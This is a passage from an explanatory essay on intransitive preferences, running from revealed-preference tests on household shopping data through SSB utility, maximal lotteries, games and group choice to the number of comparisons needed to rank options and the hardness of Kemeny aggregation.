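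Youmbi gives an example in which the two axioms give different results. A shopper spends $30 in each of three weeks. The table shows what each week's bundle of bread, cheese and wine would have cost at each week's prices.

| Prices of bread, cheese and wine | Week 1 bundle (3, 1, 7) | Week 2 bundle (7, 3, 1) | Week 3 bundle (1, 7, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1: $2, $3, $3 | $30 (bought) | $26 | $32 |
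| Week 2: $3, $2, $3 | $32 | $30 (bought) | $26 |
| Week 3: $3, $3, $2 | $26 | $32 | $30 (bought) |

In week 1 she could have bought the week 2 bundle for $26, so her choice reveals that she prefers the week 1 bundle. In the same way, she reveals that she prefers the week 2 bundle to the week 3 bundle, and the week 3 bundle to the week 1 bundle. This cycle violates SARP. Her purchases still satisfy WARP, because whenever she bought the less preferred bundle of a pair, the other cost $32, more than she spent. But no utility function that increases with quantity could explain her purchases.

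Many studies use GARP, the generalized axiom, which is like SARP but allows for indifference. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases is consistent with maximising a utility function exactly when it satisfies GARP. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) contrasts GARP with a version of WARP that also allows for indifference. This version of WARP follows from maximising any complete preference, transitive or not.

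Rose proved in 1958 that WARP and SARP are equivalent when there are only two goods. An experiment in which people divide a budget between two goods therefore can't detect a cycle without also detecting a direct contradiction. With more goods, whether WARP and SARP are equivalent depends on the prices. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2018), in *Transitivity of preferences: When does it matter?*, showed that they are equivalent exactly when the prices meet the triangular condition. This condition applies to price lists in which each price has been divided by what the shopper spent at those prices. It holds if, for every three of these lists, some weighted average of two is at least as high as the third for every good, or at most as high for every good.

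If every three lists meet the condition, a shopper cannot violate SARP without also violating WARP, whatever she buys. Suppose week 1's prices were $3, $2 and $2, with the rest unchanged. They would be no higher than the average of the other two weeks' prices, which is $3, $2.50 and $2.50. For the same cycle to occur, the week 3 bundle would have to cost at most $30 at both week 2's and week 3's prices. It would then cost at most $30 at their average, and therefore in week 1. Her week 1 purchase would then reveal that she preferred the week 1 bundle to the week 3 bundle, while the cycle requires her to reveal the reverse in week 3, so she would violate WARP.

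When there are only two goods, any three price lists meet the condition. One list has a first price that lies between the other two first prices. Some weighted average of the other two lists matches that first price, so it can differ only in the second. With three goods, the average may be higher on one remaining price and lower on the other. If even one set of three lists fails the condition, some possible purchases satisfy WARP but violate SARP.

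Cherchye and his co-authors applied the condition to two sets of household data. The first covered 1,585 Spanish households, with eight observations each on 15 nondurable goods. The condition held for 69.34% of households, so testing their choices for transitivity could add nothing to a test of WARP. The second contained average British budgets for three categories of goods in each year from 1975 to 1999. Only 2.39% of the 2,300 possible triples of years violated the condition.

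These figures describe prices and total spending, and don't depend on what anyone bought. The Spanish study therefore doesn't measure how many consumers failed to meet the transitivity criterion, although Youmbi cites it as finding that more than 65% did. The figures show that real prices seldom vary in ways that would expose a cycle. Purchases that satisfy SARP are therefore weak evidence that a household's preferences are transitive.

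### The Danish shopping data

Barcode data cover many more goods and more varied prices. Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, studied a year of purchases by 1,664 Danish households, which shopped on about 129 days each. A household buys only a few products on any day, so about 98% of the prices needed for the comparisons were missing. The researchers replaced each missing price with a random draw from the prices observed for that product, and repeated this 1,000 times per household.

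For each draw, Crawford and Pless calculated two scores for how close the household came to consistency, one using WARP and the other GARP. The scores depend on how much of each budget one must ignore before the violations disappear. On average across households, the two scores differed in 7.7% of draws.

The 7.7% is the average share of draws in which adding transitivity changed the score, not a share of households, purchases or violations. In the other 92.3%, a direct contradiction between two purchases was already as serious as any longer cycle, though some longer cycles could still have occurred. The 7.7% isn't comparable with the 2.39% from Britain, although Crawford and Pless compare them, because the British figure was a share of price triples that could have revealed a cycle.

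The result counts against cyclic preferences as an explanation of household shopping. The average consistency score was about 0.51 out of 1, and most of the inconsistency was of a kind that even a model without transitivity rules out. Some of the inconsistency may come from the imputed prices or from needs that change from day to day. The transitivity measure was slightly higher for people who described themselves as impulsive shoppers, which hints that some of the extra cycles are lapses rather than settled preferences.

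### Models that need only the weak axiom

If a shopper satisfies WARP but not SARP, a modeller needs to describe her preferences in a way that allows the cycle but rules out direct contradictions. Quah builds such a description from her demand. Suppose she spends $30 each time and we know the prices at which she would buy each bundle. She prefers bundle x to bundle y if y costs less at x's prices than x costs at y's prices. In the table, the week 2 bundle costs $26 at week 1's prices and the week 1 bundle costs $32 at week 2's prices, so she prefers the week 1 bundle by 6. The other two comparisons also give 6, and the three preferences together form the cycle.

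Quah shows that, under some further conditions, a preference of this general kind can explain any demand function that satisfies the weak axiom. He also proves, without using a fixed-point theorem, that an equilibrium exists when market demand satisfies the axiom.

Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano (2022), in *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference*, proved a counterpart to Afriat's theorem for a version of the weak axiom that allows for indifference. In their model, a person has several groups of rankings, and prefers one option to another if every ranking in at least one group agrees. For example, someone who is choosing among cars A, B and C might have one group for each thing she cares about:

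- Fuel use: CBA and ACB.
- Reliability: BAC, ABC and ACB.
- Maintenance: BCA, CBA and BAC.

All the reliability rankings put A above C, all the fuel rankings put C above B, and all the maintenance rankings put B above A. She therefore prefers A to C, C to B and B to A. But she can never prefer both A to C and C to A, because any two groups must share at least one ranking. If one group unanimously puts A above C, every other group contains a ranking that does the same, so no group can unanimously put C above A.

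Aguiar and his co-authors prove that a finite set of purchases satisfies their version of the weak axiom exactly when a model of this kind can explain it. However, the preferences may not be convex, so the person may have no best choice from some budgets. By Afriat's theorem, in contrast, purchases that satisfy GARP always fit a utility function with convex preferences, which gives a best choice from any new budget. To guarantee a best choice without transitivity, a modeller has to add a condition, such as requiring all the groups to share a ranking along any straight line of bundles.

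Youmbi tested whether this extra freedom helps to explain real spending. He used British surveys of 46,391 households from 1975 to 1999, with different households each year. One model treated the population as a mixture of people who satisfy SARP, and the other as a mixture of people who satisfy WARP. In 39 tests on overlapping blocks of years, the SARP model had five p-values below 0.05 and the WARP model had none. After a correction for the number of tests, one of the five remained significant at the 5% level and another at the 10% level.

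This is modest evidence for cyclic preferences. All five rejections come from blocks that include the years 1988 to 1992, so they may reflect a single unusual period. The WARP model also fits more easily because it permits many more patterns of behaviour, in one block 341,579 compared with 17,446. Even so, in simulations the test nearly always detected data that the model could not explain. Youmbi also cites two studies in which assuming SARP instead of WARP only slightly narrowed the revealed-preference bounds on consumer behaviour. For household demand, then, dropping transitivity may make predictions only a little less precise, but these data give weak reasons for dropping it.

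## What happens to choice under risk and to games without transitivity?

The canteen customer could balance her cyclic tastes by mixing dishes on one plate. Mr S. can't mix jobs, but he can choose a lottery that gives him a chance of getting each one.

In the standard theory of choice under risk, no lottery is better than the best single option. Each option x has a utility u(x), and lotteries are ranked by expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. An average can't exceed the highest number in it. When preferences cycle, there may be no best single option, but there can still be a best lottery.

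### Utility for pairs of lotteries

In 1982 Peter Fishburn proposed skew-symmetric bilinear utility, or SSB utility. It extends a person's strength-of-preference function v(x,y) to lotteries. To compare two lotteries p and q, pair every prize in p with every prize in q and average the strengths:

v(p,q) = Σ p(x) q(y) v(x,y)

Here p(x) is the probability of x in lottery p, q(y) is the probability of y in lottery q, and the sum runs over all pairs of prizes. She prefers p to q if the sum is positive.

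Expected utility is the special case v(x,y) = u(x) − u(y), where the sum equals the expected utility of p minus that of q. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) points out that v can have this form only if strengths add up, so that v(x,z) = v(x,y) + v(y,z). This additivity rules out cycles, because the strengths around a cycle would have to total zero although each is positive.

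SSB utility drops the standard theory's independence assumption as well as transitivity. Under independence, someone who prefers A to B must also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. Suppose she prefers A to B with strength 1, B to C with strength 2 and C to A with strength 3. In SSB utility, the strength of her preference for the first toss over the second is the average of v(A,B), v(A,C), v(C,B) and v(C,C), which is (1 − 3 − 2 + 0)/4 = −1. She therefore prefers the toss between B and C, although she prefers A to B.

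This calculation treats the two tosses as separate. If one coin decides both, tails gives her C either way, so only the comparison of A with B matters. *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Fishburn and LaValle, 1987) extends SSB utility to such cases by comparing options state by state, as regret theory does.

### The best lottery in a cycle

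For the person with strengths 1, 2 and 3, the best lottery gives A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 1/6. To check it, compare it with each option:

- Against A, its chance of B counts −1 × 1/2 and its chance of C counts 3 × 1/6. The total is −1/2 + 1/2 = 0.
- Against B, its chance of A counts 1 × 1/3 and its chance of C counts −2 × 1/6. The total is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.
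- Against C, its chance of A counts −3 × 1/3 and its chance of B counts 2 × 1/2. The total is −1 + 1 = 0.

The lottery ties with all three options, so it also ties with every lottery over them, and she prefers none of these to it. In any cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the strength of preference between the other two. B gets the largest probability because her strongest preference is for C over A. She may prefer C to a lottery with a good chance of A, and B is the option she prefers to C.

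*Oracle-based Algorithms for Optimizing Sophisticated Decision Criteria* (Gilbert, 2017) gives an example with three dice. Each player secretly picks a die, and the higher roll wins. Die A has faces 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4; die B has 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6; and die C has 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5. A beats B in 25 of 36 rolls, B beats C in 21, and C beats A in 21. The winning margins are 14, 6 and 6 rolls, so the best lottery over the dice picks A with probability 3/13, B with probability 3/13 and C with probability 7/13.

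A lottery is maximal if a person prefers no other lottery to it. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a maximal lottery exists for any finite set of options. Suppose two players each name an option simultaneously. If the first names x and the second names y, the second gives the first v(x,y) points, or receives points if v(x,y) is negative. By the theorem, there is a number V such that the first player has a lottery that wins at least V points on average whatever the second does, and the second has a lottery that keeps the first player's average winnings at or below V whatever the first does.

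The two players are in identical positions, so V must be zero. If some lottery guaranteed the first player a profit, it would guarantee the second player one too, and they can't both profit when one pays the other. So there is a lottery p for which v(p,y) is at least zero for every y, and this p is maximal. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), which also uses the name "von Neumann winner", recommends this solution for intransitive preferences because it always exists and requires only pairwise comparisons.

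### Would anyone choose by lot?

Gilbert suspects that people may refuse to follow a randomized plan. One good reason is that a maximal lottery is best only before the draw. Someone who prefers C to A and draws A will want to swap it for C.

In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt reply to the money pump, but the same problem limits their reply. They argue that the pump works only because it never offers all the lotteries over the three options at once. Someone who could choose any lottery would pick her favourite and have no wish to trade it. That protects her until the lottery is drawn, but not after she has drawn A and somebody offers her C for a dollar.

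If she won't use a lottery, she can pick the option whose worst defeat is smallest. That is B, which loses to A by 1, while A loses to C by 3 and C loses to B by 2. This is a reasonable compromise, but she still prefers A to B.

Options can also be mixed without using chance. Someone choosing lunch every day could have A on a third of days, B on half and C on a sixth, and a government can divide a budget among programs. Maximal lotteries are easier to accept in these cases than for a one-time choice.

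### Decisions in stages

Mr S. planned his trades by working backwards from the last one. This method always finds the best plan under expected utility, but with cyclic preferences the result can depend on the order in which the options arrive.

Suppose the person with strengths 1, 2 and 3 can take B today or choose between A and C tomorrow. Tomorrow she would choose C, so today she is choosing between B and C, and she takes B. By the same reasoning, she takes A if A is offered today with B and C tomorrow, and she takes C if C is offered today with A and B tomorrow. If she instead compared all her strategies at the outset, she would find the same maximal lottery in every case.

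LaValle and Fishburn (1988), in *Context-Dependent Choice with Nonlinear and Nontransitive Preferences*, compare choosing from all the options at once with two procedures that first choose a subset and then choose from it. All three procedures give definite answers, which coincide when preferences are fully transitive but can differ radically when preferences are intransitive. LaValle and Fishburn accept that this can count as an argument for transitivity, but they argue that intelligent people have good reasons for cyclic preferences in too many settings for a theory of rational choice to exclude such preferences.

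Working backwards can even lead to a plan that is plainly worse than another. Suppose she rolls a die and then gets one of these offers:

- On a 1 or 2, she can have B for free or A for $1.
- On a 3 or 4, she can have C for free or B for $1.
- On a 5 or 6, she can have A for free or C for $1.

If $1 matters little to her, she will pay it no matter what she rolls. She then has an equal chance of ending up with A, B or C, which she would also have had if she never paid.

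Working backwards relies on both independence and transitivity. Independence ensures that improving the choice after one roll improves the whole plan, and transitivity ensures that a series of such improvements leaves her with a better plan than she started with. In this case, improving the choice after every roll only shuffles the three options and costs her a dollar.

Independence fails under SSB utility. If we ignore the dollar and change the plan of never paying so that a roll of 1 or 2 gives A instead of B, the new plan gives A two-thirds of the time and C one-third of the time. She likes the new plan less than the old one, by a third of a point, even though she prefers A to B.

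If the price is negligible, her best plan is to take the free option if she rolls a 1, 2, 5 or 6 and toss a coin between B and C if she rolls a 3 or 4. This gives her A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 1/6, which is the maximal lottery. But if she rolls a 1, she will want to pay for A. She can therefore carry out the plan only if she can commit to it in the way McClennen called resolute choice.

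### Finding the best plan

*Decision Analysis Under States-Additive SSB Preferences* (LaValle and Fishburn, 1987) shows how to find optimal choices in the state-by-state version of SSB utility. The modeller lists every complete strategy in a table and uses linear programming, which maximizes a weighted sum under linear constraints. If the preferences are transitive, this version reduces to expected utility, and the modeller can instead work backwards from the last decision.

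The disadvantage is that the table can get very large. She can accept or refuse each of the three possible offers after the die roll, so she has eight strategies. With 20 such offers she would have more than a million, whereas working backwards would take only 20 comparisons.

Gilbert found a way to avoid the table for ordinary SSB utility. His linear program assigns a probability to each branch of the tree instead of to each strategy, so its size grows only in line with the tree's. This works because, once a rival plan is fixed, each outcome x has a single score, its average strength against that plan. A computer can then work backwards through the tree with these scores to find the strategy that does best against the rival. A plan is optimal if no strategy can beat it.

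This works only if the person accepts randomized plans. Gilbert proved that finding the best plan without randomization is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large tree.

Some of these difficulties come from giving up independence and would remain even if preferences were transitive. In weighted expected utility, each option has a utility u and a positive weight w, and the person ranks lotteries by their average u divided by their average w. This is a form of SSB utility, with v(x,y) = u(x)w(y) − u(y)w(x), that is always transitive but can violate independence. Gilbert shows that this model always has an optimal plan without randomization, which a computer can find quickly, although backward reasoning can still fail. So the need for lotteries comes from cycles, but backward reasoning can fail because of either cycles or the loss of independence.

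But backward reasoning does not require a utility function. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) show that it works for complete and transitive preferences if improving one branch never makes the whole plan worse. For example, someone might rank every plan with any chance of disaster below every plan with none. No expected utility function can represent this ranking, but they can still plan backwards.

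### Decisions that go on indefinitely

Later work extends these ideas to Markov decision processes, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action, and the action and current state determine the probability of each possible next state. *Solving MDPs with Skew Symmetric Bilinear Utility Functions*, by Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues, covers processes that end after a fixed number of steps. Their algorithm solves the game between a few plans, finds the plan that does best against the solution, adds that plan to the game and repeats. They tested it on a television contest.

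Colaço Carr and colleagues (2026) studied processes that can go on forever. In their model, v compares one state-action pair with another. For example, a robot's designer might prefer whichever pair is better on two of the three criteria of position, speed and stability. Such preferences can form a cycle like the one among May's marriage partners. The researchers judge a policy by its average strength against other policies over the long run.

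They proved that some optimal policy depends only on the current state, though it may choose actions at random. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are more than a million non-random policies of this kind, but a linear program with 51 variables finds an optimal policy among all policies, random or not. The program is this small because how policies compare depends only on the share of time each spends on each combination of state and action. They also require that every fixed, non-random policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states.

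This result is encouraging because ordinary Markov decision processes belong to the same complexity class. But it depends on restricting the model to comparing moments, so the model can't represent someone whose preferences between two complete histories depend on how the events in each one fit together.

### Keeping independence instead

A modeller can also keep independence and drop only transitivity. Under the expected utility theorem, preferences over lotteries have an expected utility function exactly when they are complete, transitive, continuous and independent. Hara and colleagues showed that without transitivity, a set of groups of utility functions replaces the single function. The person prefers lottery p to lottery q if, in at least one group, every function gives p the higher expected utility.

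Any two groups must share a function, for the same reason that any two groups of car rankings in the last section had to share a ranking. For example, suppose a person has one utility function for each voter's ranking in Condorcet's example, and each pair of functions forms a group. The groups then correspond to his three majorities, so the person's preferences cycle.

The more transitive the preferences are, the simpler the groups can be.

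| Assumption about transitivity | Groups of utility functions |
|---|---|
| None | Any two groups share a function |
| No strict cycles | One function belongs to every group |
| Strict preference is transitive | There is only one group |
| Full transitivity | There is only one group, with one function |

The SSB approach has little in common with this one. Hara and colleagues note that an SSB utility satisfying independence is just expected utility, so SSB preferences can cycle only if they violate independence.

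If a modeller allows strict cycles, keeping independence can therefore mean that no lottery is best. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and her preferences satisfy independence. If a lottery gives her a chance of B, independence implies that she prefers a lottery with that chance moved to A. In the same way, she prefers to move a chance of C to B, or a chance of A to C. Every lottery over the three options gives her a chance of at least one of them, so there is always another lottery she prefers. This is a strong reason to prefer SSB utility when cycles matter and the modeller needs to predict a choice.

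### What acyclic preferences still allow

The results are better if preferences satisfy independence and have no strict cycles, because one utility function, u, then belongs to every group. If an option has the highest possible expected u, the functions in a group can't all rank another option above it. Hara and colleagues use this to show that a person choosing among all lotteries over a finite set of prizes can always make a best choice by taking the prize with the highest u for sure, so she never has to choose at random.

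Preference reversals don't require a strict cycle. Suppose someone prefers $37 to a 90% chance of $50, and prefers that bet to a 50% chance of $100, but is indifferent between the second bet and $37. Her selling price for a bet is the lowest sum above which she would rather have the money. Her price is below $37 for the first bet and at least $37 for the second, so she prices the second bet higher even though she prefers the first. Like the canteen customer, she has two strict preferences and is indifferent where a cycle would require a third.

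A person may choose one bet over another yet put a higher price on the second. Hara and colleagues prove that acyclic preferences that allow this reversal can satisfy independence and always favour better chances of more money. The reversal is impossible if strict preference is transitive, because if she prefers a sum of money to the first bet, she also prefers it to the second. Researchers who infer preferences from prices are therefore assuming more than the absence of cycles.

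With expected utility, an investor who dislikes risk and is indifferent among several assets considers any portfolio of them at least as good as each one alone. Hara and colleagues show that this remains true for two assets under a wide class of intransitive preferences, but can fail for three even when strict preference is transitive.

In their counterexample, an investor has two utility functions and prefers one asset to another only if it ranks higher under both. Under the first function, every dollar adds the same utility. The second is more risk-averse, with each dollar up to $30 adding seven times as much utility as each dollar after that. The assets, with amounts rescaled to dollars, are $30 for sure, a 5/8 chance of $120 and a 3/8 chance of $240. The second and third assets depend on the same random event, and the second pays whenever the third does.

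| Investment | Average payoff | Average on the cautious function |
|---|---|---|
| Asset 1: $30 for sure | $30 | 210 |
| Asset 2: 5/8 chance of $120 | $75 | 187.5 |
| Asset 3: 3/8 chance of $240 | $90 | 157.5 |
| One-third asset 1, two-thirds asset 3 | $70 | 175 |

The two functions rank the assets in opposite orders, so she is indifferent among all three. But both functions rank asset 2 above the portfolio, so she strictly prefers asset 2. Moving a twentieth of the portfolio into asset 2 doesn't change this.

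The principle holds for two assets because a single function is enough. If some function ranks asset 1 at least as high as asset 3, it also ranks any mixture of the two at least as high as asset 3, since it is risk-averse. In the example with three assets, one function ranks asset 1 above asset 2 and the other ranks asset 3 above asset 2, but neither ranks both above asset 2. Intransitive indifference, which looked like a minor problem for the coffee drinker, here overturns a standard piece of investment advice, even though the investor has no strict cycle.

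### Games

Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would prefer to change strategy if the others kept theirs. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has one, if the players maximize expected utility and can choose their strategies at random.

His result still holds for players with acyclic preferences that satisfy independence. Hara and colleagues choose for each player a utility function that belongs to all of that player's groups, and find a Nash equilibrium for these functions. No player can raise the value of the chosen function by changing strategy, so no change can raise the values of all the functions in any one group. The strategies are therefore also an equilibrium under the players' original preferences.

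If players' preferences have strict cycles, whether a finite game must have an equilibrium depends on independence. Fishburn and Robert Rosenthal proved in 1986 that every finite game has an equilibrium if the players have SSB utilities, even if their preferences cycle. If their preferences satisfy independence instead, there may be no equilibrium. Suppose one player has three strategies, which lead to A, B and C whatever the others do, and her preferences among these outcomes cycle. She can improve on any strategy, including a random one, by shifting some probability from one outcome to another she prefers.

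Still, *Coalitional strategic games* proves that an equilibrium exists if each player has only two strategies, which she can mix, even if preferences over the results are cyclic. When the other players' strategies are fixed, a player has only two basic results to compare, and under independence the better one is at least as good as any mixture of the two. Her cycles may involve results that she could reach only if other players changed their strategies, so they don't prevent her from having a best response.

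### Groups

SSB utility also provides a way around Arrow's theorem. Arrow proved that no procedure for combining rankings satisfies all of his conditions. Brandl and Brandt drop the requirement of transitivity and let people choose mixtures of the original options. They assume that individual and group preferences over mixtures are continuous and convex and meet a mild symmetry condition. People may have any preferences over the original options. The procedure must respect unanimous preferences, compare the options in any set without regard to options outside it, and treat everyone alike.

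Only one procedure meets these conditions. Each person's strength of preference between two original options must be 1, 0 or −1, so she prefers whichever of two lotteries is more likely to give her the option she likes better. The group's strength of preference is the sum of its members' strengths. For two original options, this sum is the majority margin, the number of people who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. The group chooses a maximal lottery, which picks the Condorcet winner with certainty if there is one.

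Brandl and Brandt illustrate this with 100 delegates and four proposals for dividing a national budget. Twenty-five delegates rank the proposals ABCD, 20 rank them BACD, 45 CADB and 10 DBCA. A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10 and C beats A by 10. By the rule for cycles of three, the best mixture of A, B and C is 1/6 A, 1/6 B and 2/3 C, and this mixture also beats D.

| Department | A | B | C | D | Group's choice |
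|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 25.0% |
| Transportation | 30% | 10% | 30% | 30% | 26.7% |
| Health | 20% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 30.0% |
| Military | 10% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 18.3% |

The delegates can divide the money in these proportions instead of drawing lots. If somebody withdraws proposal D, the result stays the same.

Giving up transitivity greatly changes what is possible. Brandl and Brandt show that if everyone must instead maximize expected utility, a procedure can meet the corresponding conditions only when each person sorts the options into two classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable. In that case, the procedure is approval voting, in which people vote for as many options as they like.

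But Brandl and Brandt's procedure requires people to compare lotteries in a particular way. The 25 delegates who rank the proposals ABCD must be indifferent between C and an even chance of A or D, however terrible they think D is. Even delegates who rank all the proposals consistently may have cyclic preferences over lotteries, as in the Steinhaus–Trybuła paradox. Brandl and Brandt cite experimental support for this way of comparing lotteries, but the most common cycle in Butler and Pogrebna's most successful triple ran in the opposite direction to the one it predicts.

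The assumptions are also restrictive for real budgets because they rule out diminishing returns to spending and departments whose work complements each other, as Brandl and Brandt acknowledge. A delegate who thinks new hospitals are of little use without roads to reach them may judge a mixed budget very differently from the proposals that went into it.

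## How much more data and computation does a model need if preferences may cycle?

A utility function for 100 options needs only 99 numbers, because in most models of noisy choice only the differences between utilities matter, so the modeller can set one option's utility to zero. If preferences may cycle, a model may need a separate number for each of the 4,950 pairs of options. The data and computation needed to estimate these numbers depend on what the modeller wants to know and how noisy the answers are.

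### Comparisons without errors

Suppose a person never makes a mistake and never changes her mind. If a researcher knows that her preferences are a total order, he can rank the options one at a time. He asks her to compare each new option with the middle one of those already ranked, then with the middle one of the half where it belongs, and so on. For 100 options this takes at most 573 comparisons. No method can guarantee fewer than 525, because there are 100! possible orders and, in the worst case, each answer rules out at most half of those that remain.

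If preferences may cycle, no answer implies any other, so the researcher needs all 4,950 comparisons to learn every preference, about nine times as many as when preferences are transitive.

Finding a single best option takes far fewer comparisons. With a total order, a knockout tournament among 100 options takes 99, since each comparison eliminates one option. Without transitivity, an option that beats all the others still wins the knockout, but there may be no such option, so the researcher has to check the winner against every option it hasn't met. In a balanced knockout, the winner has met at least six, which leaves at most 93 to check, for a total of 192 comparisons in the worst case. In *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions*, Dey (2016) gives the general formula, 2n − ⌊log₂ n⌋ − 2, and reports that no method can do better in the worst case.

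If no option beats all the others, the researcher needs another standard, and he may again have to compare every pair. Suppose he wants every option with the most wins, as in Copeland's method. With 99 options, each might beat exactly 49 others, so all of them tie for first. Reversing any one answer would break the tie, so he can't be sure of the result until he has asked about every pair. Dey also proves that finding the options in a maximal lottery can take a number of comparisons proportional to the square of the number of options. The researcher needs far fewer comparisons if every option in a small group beats every option outside it, even if preferences cycle within the group.

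### Comparisons with noise

When answers vary, the researcher has to ask about each pair repeatedly. Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, use a simple rule: if one option wins with a probability of at least 1/2 + ε, then (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ) comparisons are enough to identify it with an error probability of at most δ. With a 5% risk of error, this comes to about 185 comparisons for an option that wins 60% of the time and more than 18,000 for one that wins 51% of the time.

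Some pairs may be nearly tied, so researchers usually settle for an option that no other beats by more than a small margin, or a ranking that never places an option below one it beats by more than that margin. The table shows how the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of options, n, ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors.

| Assumption | Finding a best option | Ranking all options |
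|---|---|---|
| Strong stochastic transitivity, with a cap on leads | n | n log n |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | n | n² |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | n | n² |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | n² | n² |
| None | n² | n² |

Under the cap in the top row, A's lead over C is at most A's lead over B plus B's lead over C, where a lead is the amount by which an option's share of choices exceeds one half. Computer scientists call this cap the stochastic triangle inequality, but it differs from the triangle inequality that mixtures of orders obey. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both the cap and strong transitivity. *The Limits of Maxing, Ranking, and Preference Learning* (Falahatgar, Jain and colleagues, 2018) gives the results for finding a best option under weak and moderate transitivity. *Maxing and Ranking with Few Assumptions* (Falahatgar, Hao and colleagues) proves those for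 strong transitivity without the cap.

The last two rows are the same, so ruling out cycles saves very little by itself when choices are noisy. The savings come from the stronger grades of transitivity, which also limit how large the leads can be.

Suppose an option nearly ties with 98 of its rivals but loses badly to the 99th. Weak transitivity allows this, and the researcher may have to try most of the rivals to find the one that shows the option isn't best. If many options are like this, he has to repeat the search for each of them. Strong transitivity removes the need to search, because the top option must beat the option by at least as much as any other rival does. Comparing it with the top option, or with one nearly as good, is enough to show that it isn't best.

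Ranking is harder because, even under strong transitivity, the top option could always beat the bottom one while every other pair is nearly tied. A ranking that reversed those two options would be badly wrong, but data on the other 4,949 pairs wouldn't reveal which two they were. The cap rules this out because, under it, two tiny leads can't add up to a large one.

*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) describes a relaxed version of strong transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, A's lead over C only has to be at least 1/γ of the larger of A's lead over B and B's lead over C. In the knockout method of Falahatgar and colleagues, the number of comparisons needed to find a best option grows with γ², so halving the required lead quadruples the number of comparisons.

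An easier goal, which requires none of these assumptions, is to find the Borda winner, the option with the highest chance of beating a randomly chosen rival. That chance is the option's Borda score, and a researcher can estimate it by comparing the option with random rivals and counting its wins, whether or not preferences cycle. Falahatgar and colleagues show that finding an option with nearly the highest Borda score takes on the order of n comparisons, and ranking the options by Borda score takes on the order of n log n. A Borda winner also always exists, whereas *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) notes that MSLR-WEB10k, a real dataset for ranking search results, has no option that beats all the others. However, the Borda winner can lose to another option in a direct comparison.

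These savings depend more on the transitivity assumption than on the Bradley–Terry formula. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) finds that, with the same amount of data, any strongly transitive set of choice probabilities can be estimated almost as accurately as one that follows a specific formula. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) similarly finds that assuming such a formula doesn't reduce the number of comparisons needed to rank items when answers are noisy.

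### When cycles make the search easier

Allowing cycles doesn't always require more data. In the duelling bandits problem, a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees which one wins a noisy comparison. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, assume only that some option beats all the others. The learner can identify that option by showing either that it beats each of the others or that each of the others loses to at least one option.

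Suppose there are 100 options and the best one beats each of the others 51% of the time. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, confirming that it is the best by comparing it with each of the others takes 99/0.01², or about a million comparisons. But suppose preferences among the other 99 are cyclic, so that each option loses 70% of the time against each of 25 others. The learner can then eliminate all 99 with about 10,000 comparisons, because for each one it can easily find an opponent that clearly beats it.

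This shortcut wouldn't exist if the options were strongly transitive, because the best option would be every other option's toughest opponent and no lead could be larger than one percentage point. Saad and colleagues describe a method that finds the more efficient approach without knowing the leads in advance, and they prove that no method can do much better.

### Why the nearest order is hard to find

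A modeller who wants a ranking from cyclic comparisons might look for the order that disagrees with the fewest of them. This is easy for a single cycle of three options, because reversing any one comparison removes the cycle. With more options, cycles can overlap, so one reversal may break several of them, and the best set of reversals depends on all the cycles together.

Computer scientists draw each answer as an arrow from the preferred option to the other one. Finding the fewest arrows to reverse so that no cycles remain is called the feedback arc set problem. It is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) reports that proving NP-hardness when every pair of options has an arrow was a long-standing open problem until three separate proofs, two of them from 2006.

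The problem is just as hard when the cycles come from a few people who each have a total order. The Kemeny method looks for the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements, added up over all the voters. For example, if Condorcet's three voters rank ABC, BCA and CAB, the ranking ABC disagrees with BCA on two pairs and with CAB on two, for a total of four. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) proves that three voters are enough to make the problem NP-hard, which had been an open question for 25 years. The AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the proof. With two voters the problem is easy, because either voter's own ranking has the fewest possible disagreements.

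The proof converts another hard problem, MAX CUT, into a ranking problem. MAX CUT is the problem of dividing the points of a network into a left and a right group so that as many links as possible run between the groups.

1. Replace each point with a block of options whose majority preferences cycle. The block has two internal orders with equally few disagreements. One stands for "left" and the other for "right".
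2. Replace each link with two further options. One causes fewer disagreements if at least one end of the link is on the left, and the other does so if at least one end is on the right.
3. Both savings are possible only if the ends are on different sides. The ranking with the fewest disagreements therefore reveals the division with the most links between the groups.
4. Choose three voters' rankings that produce exactly these majorities.

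*The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) shows that even checking whether a proposed order is the nearest one can be hard.

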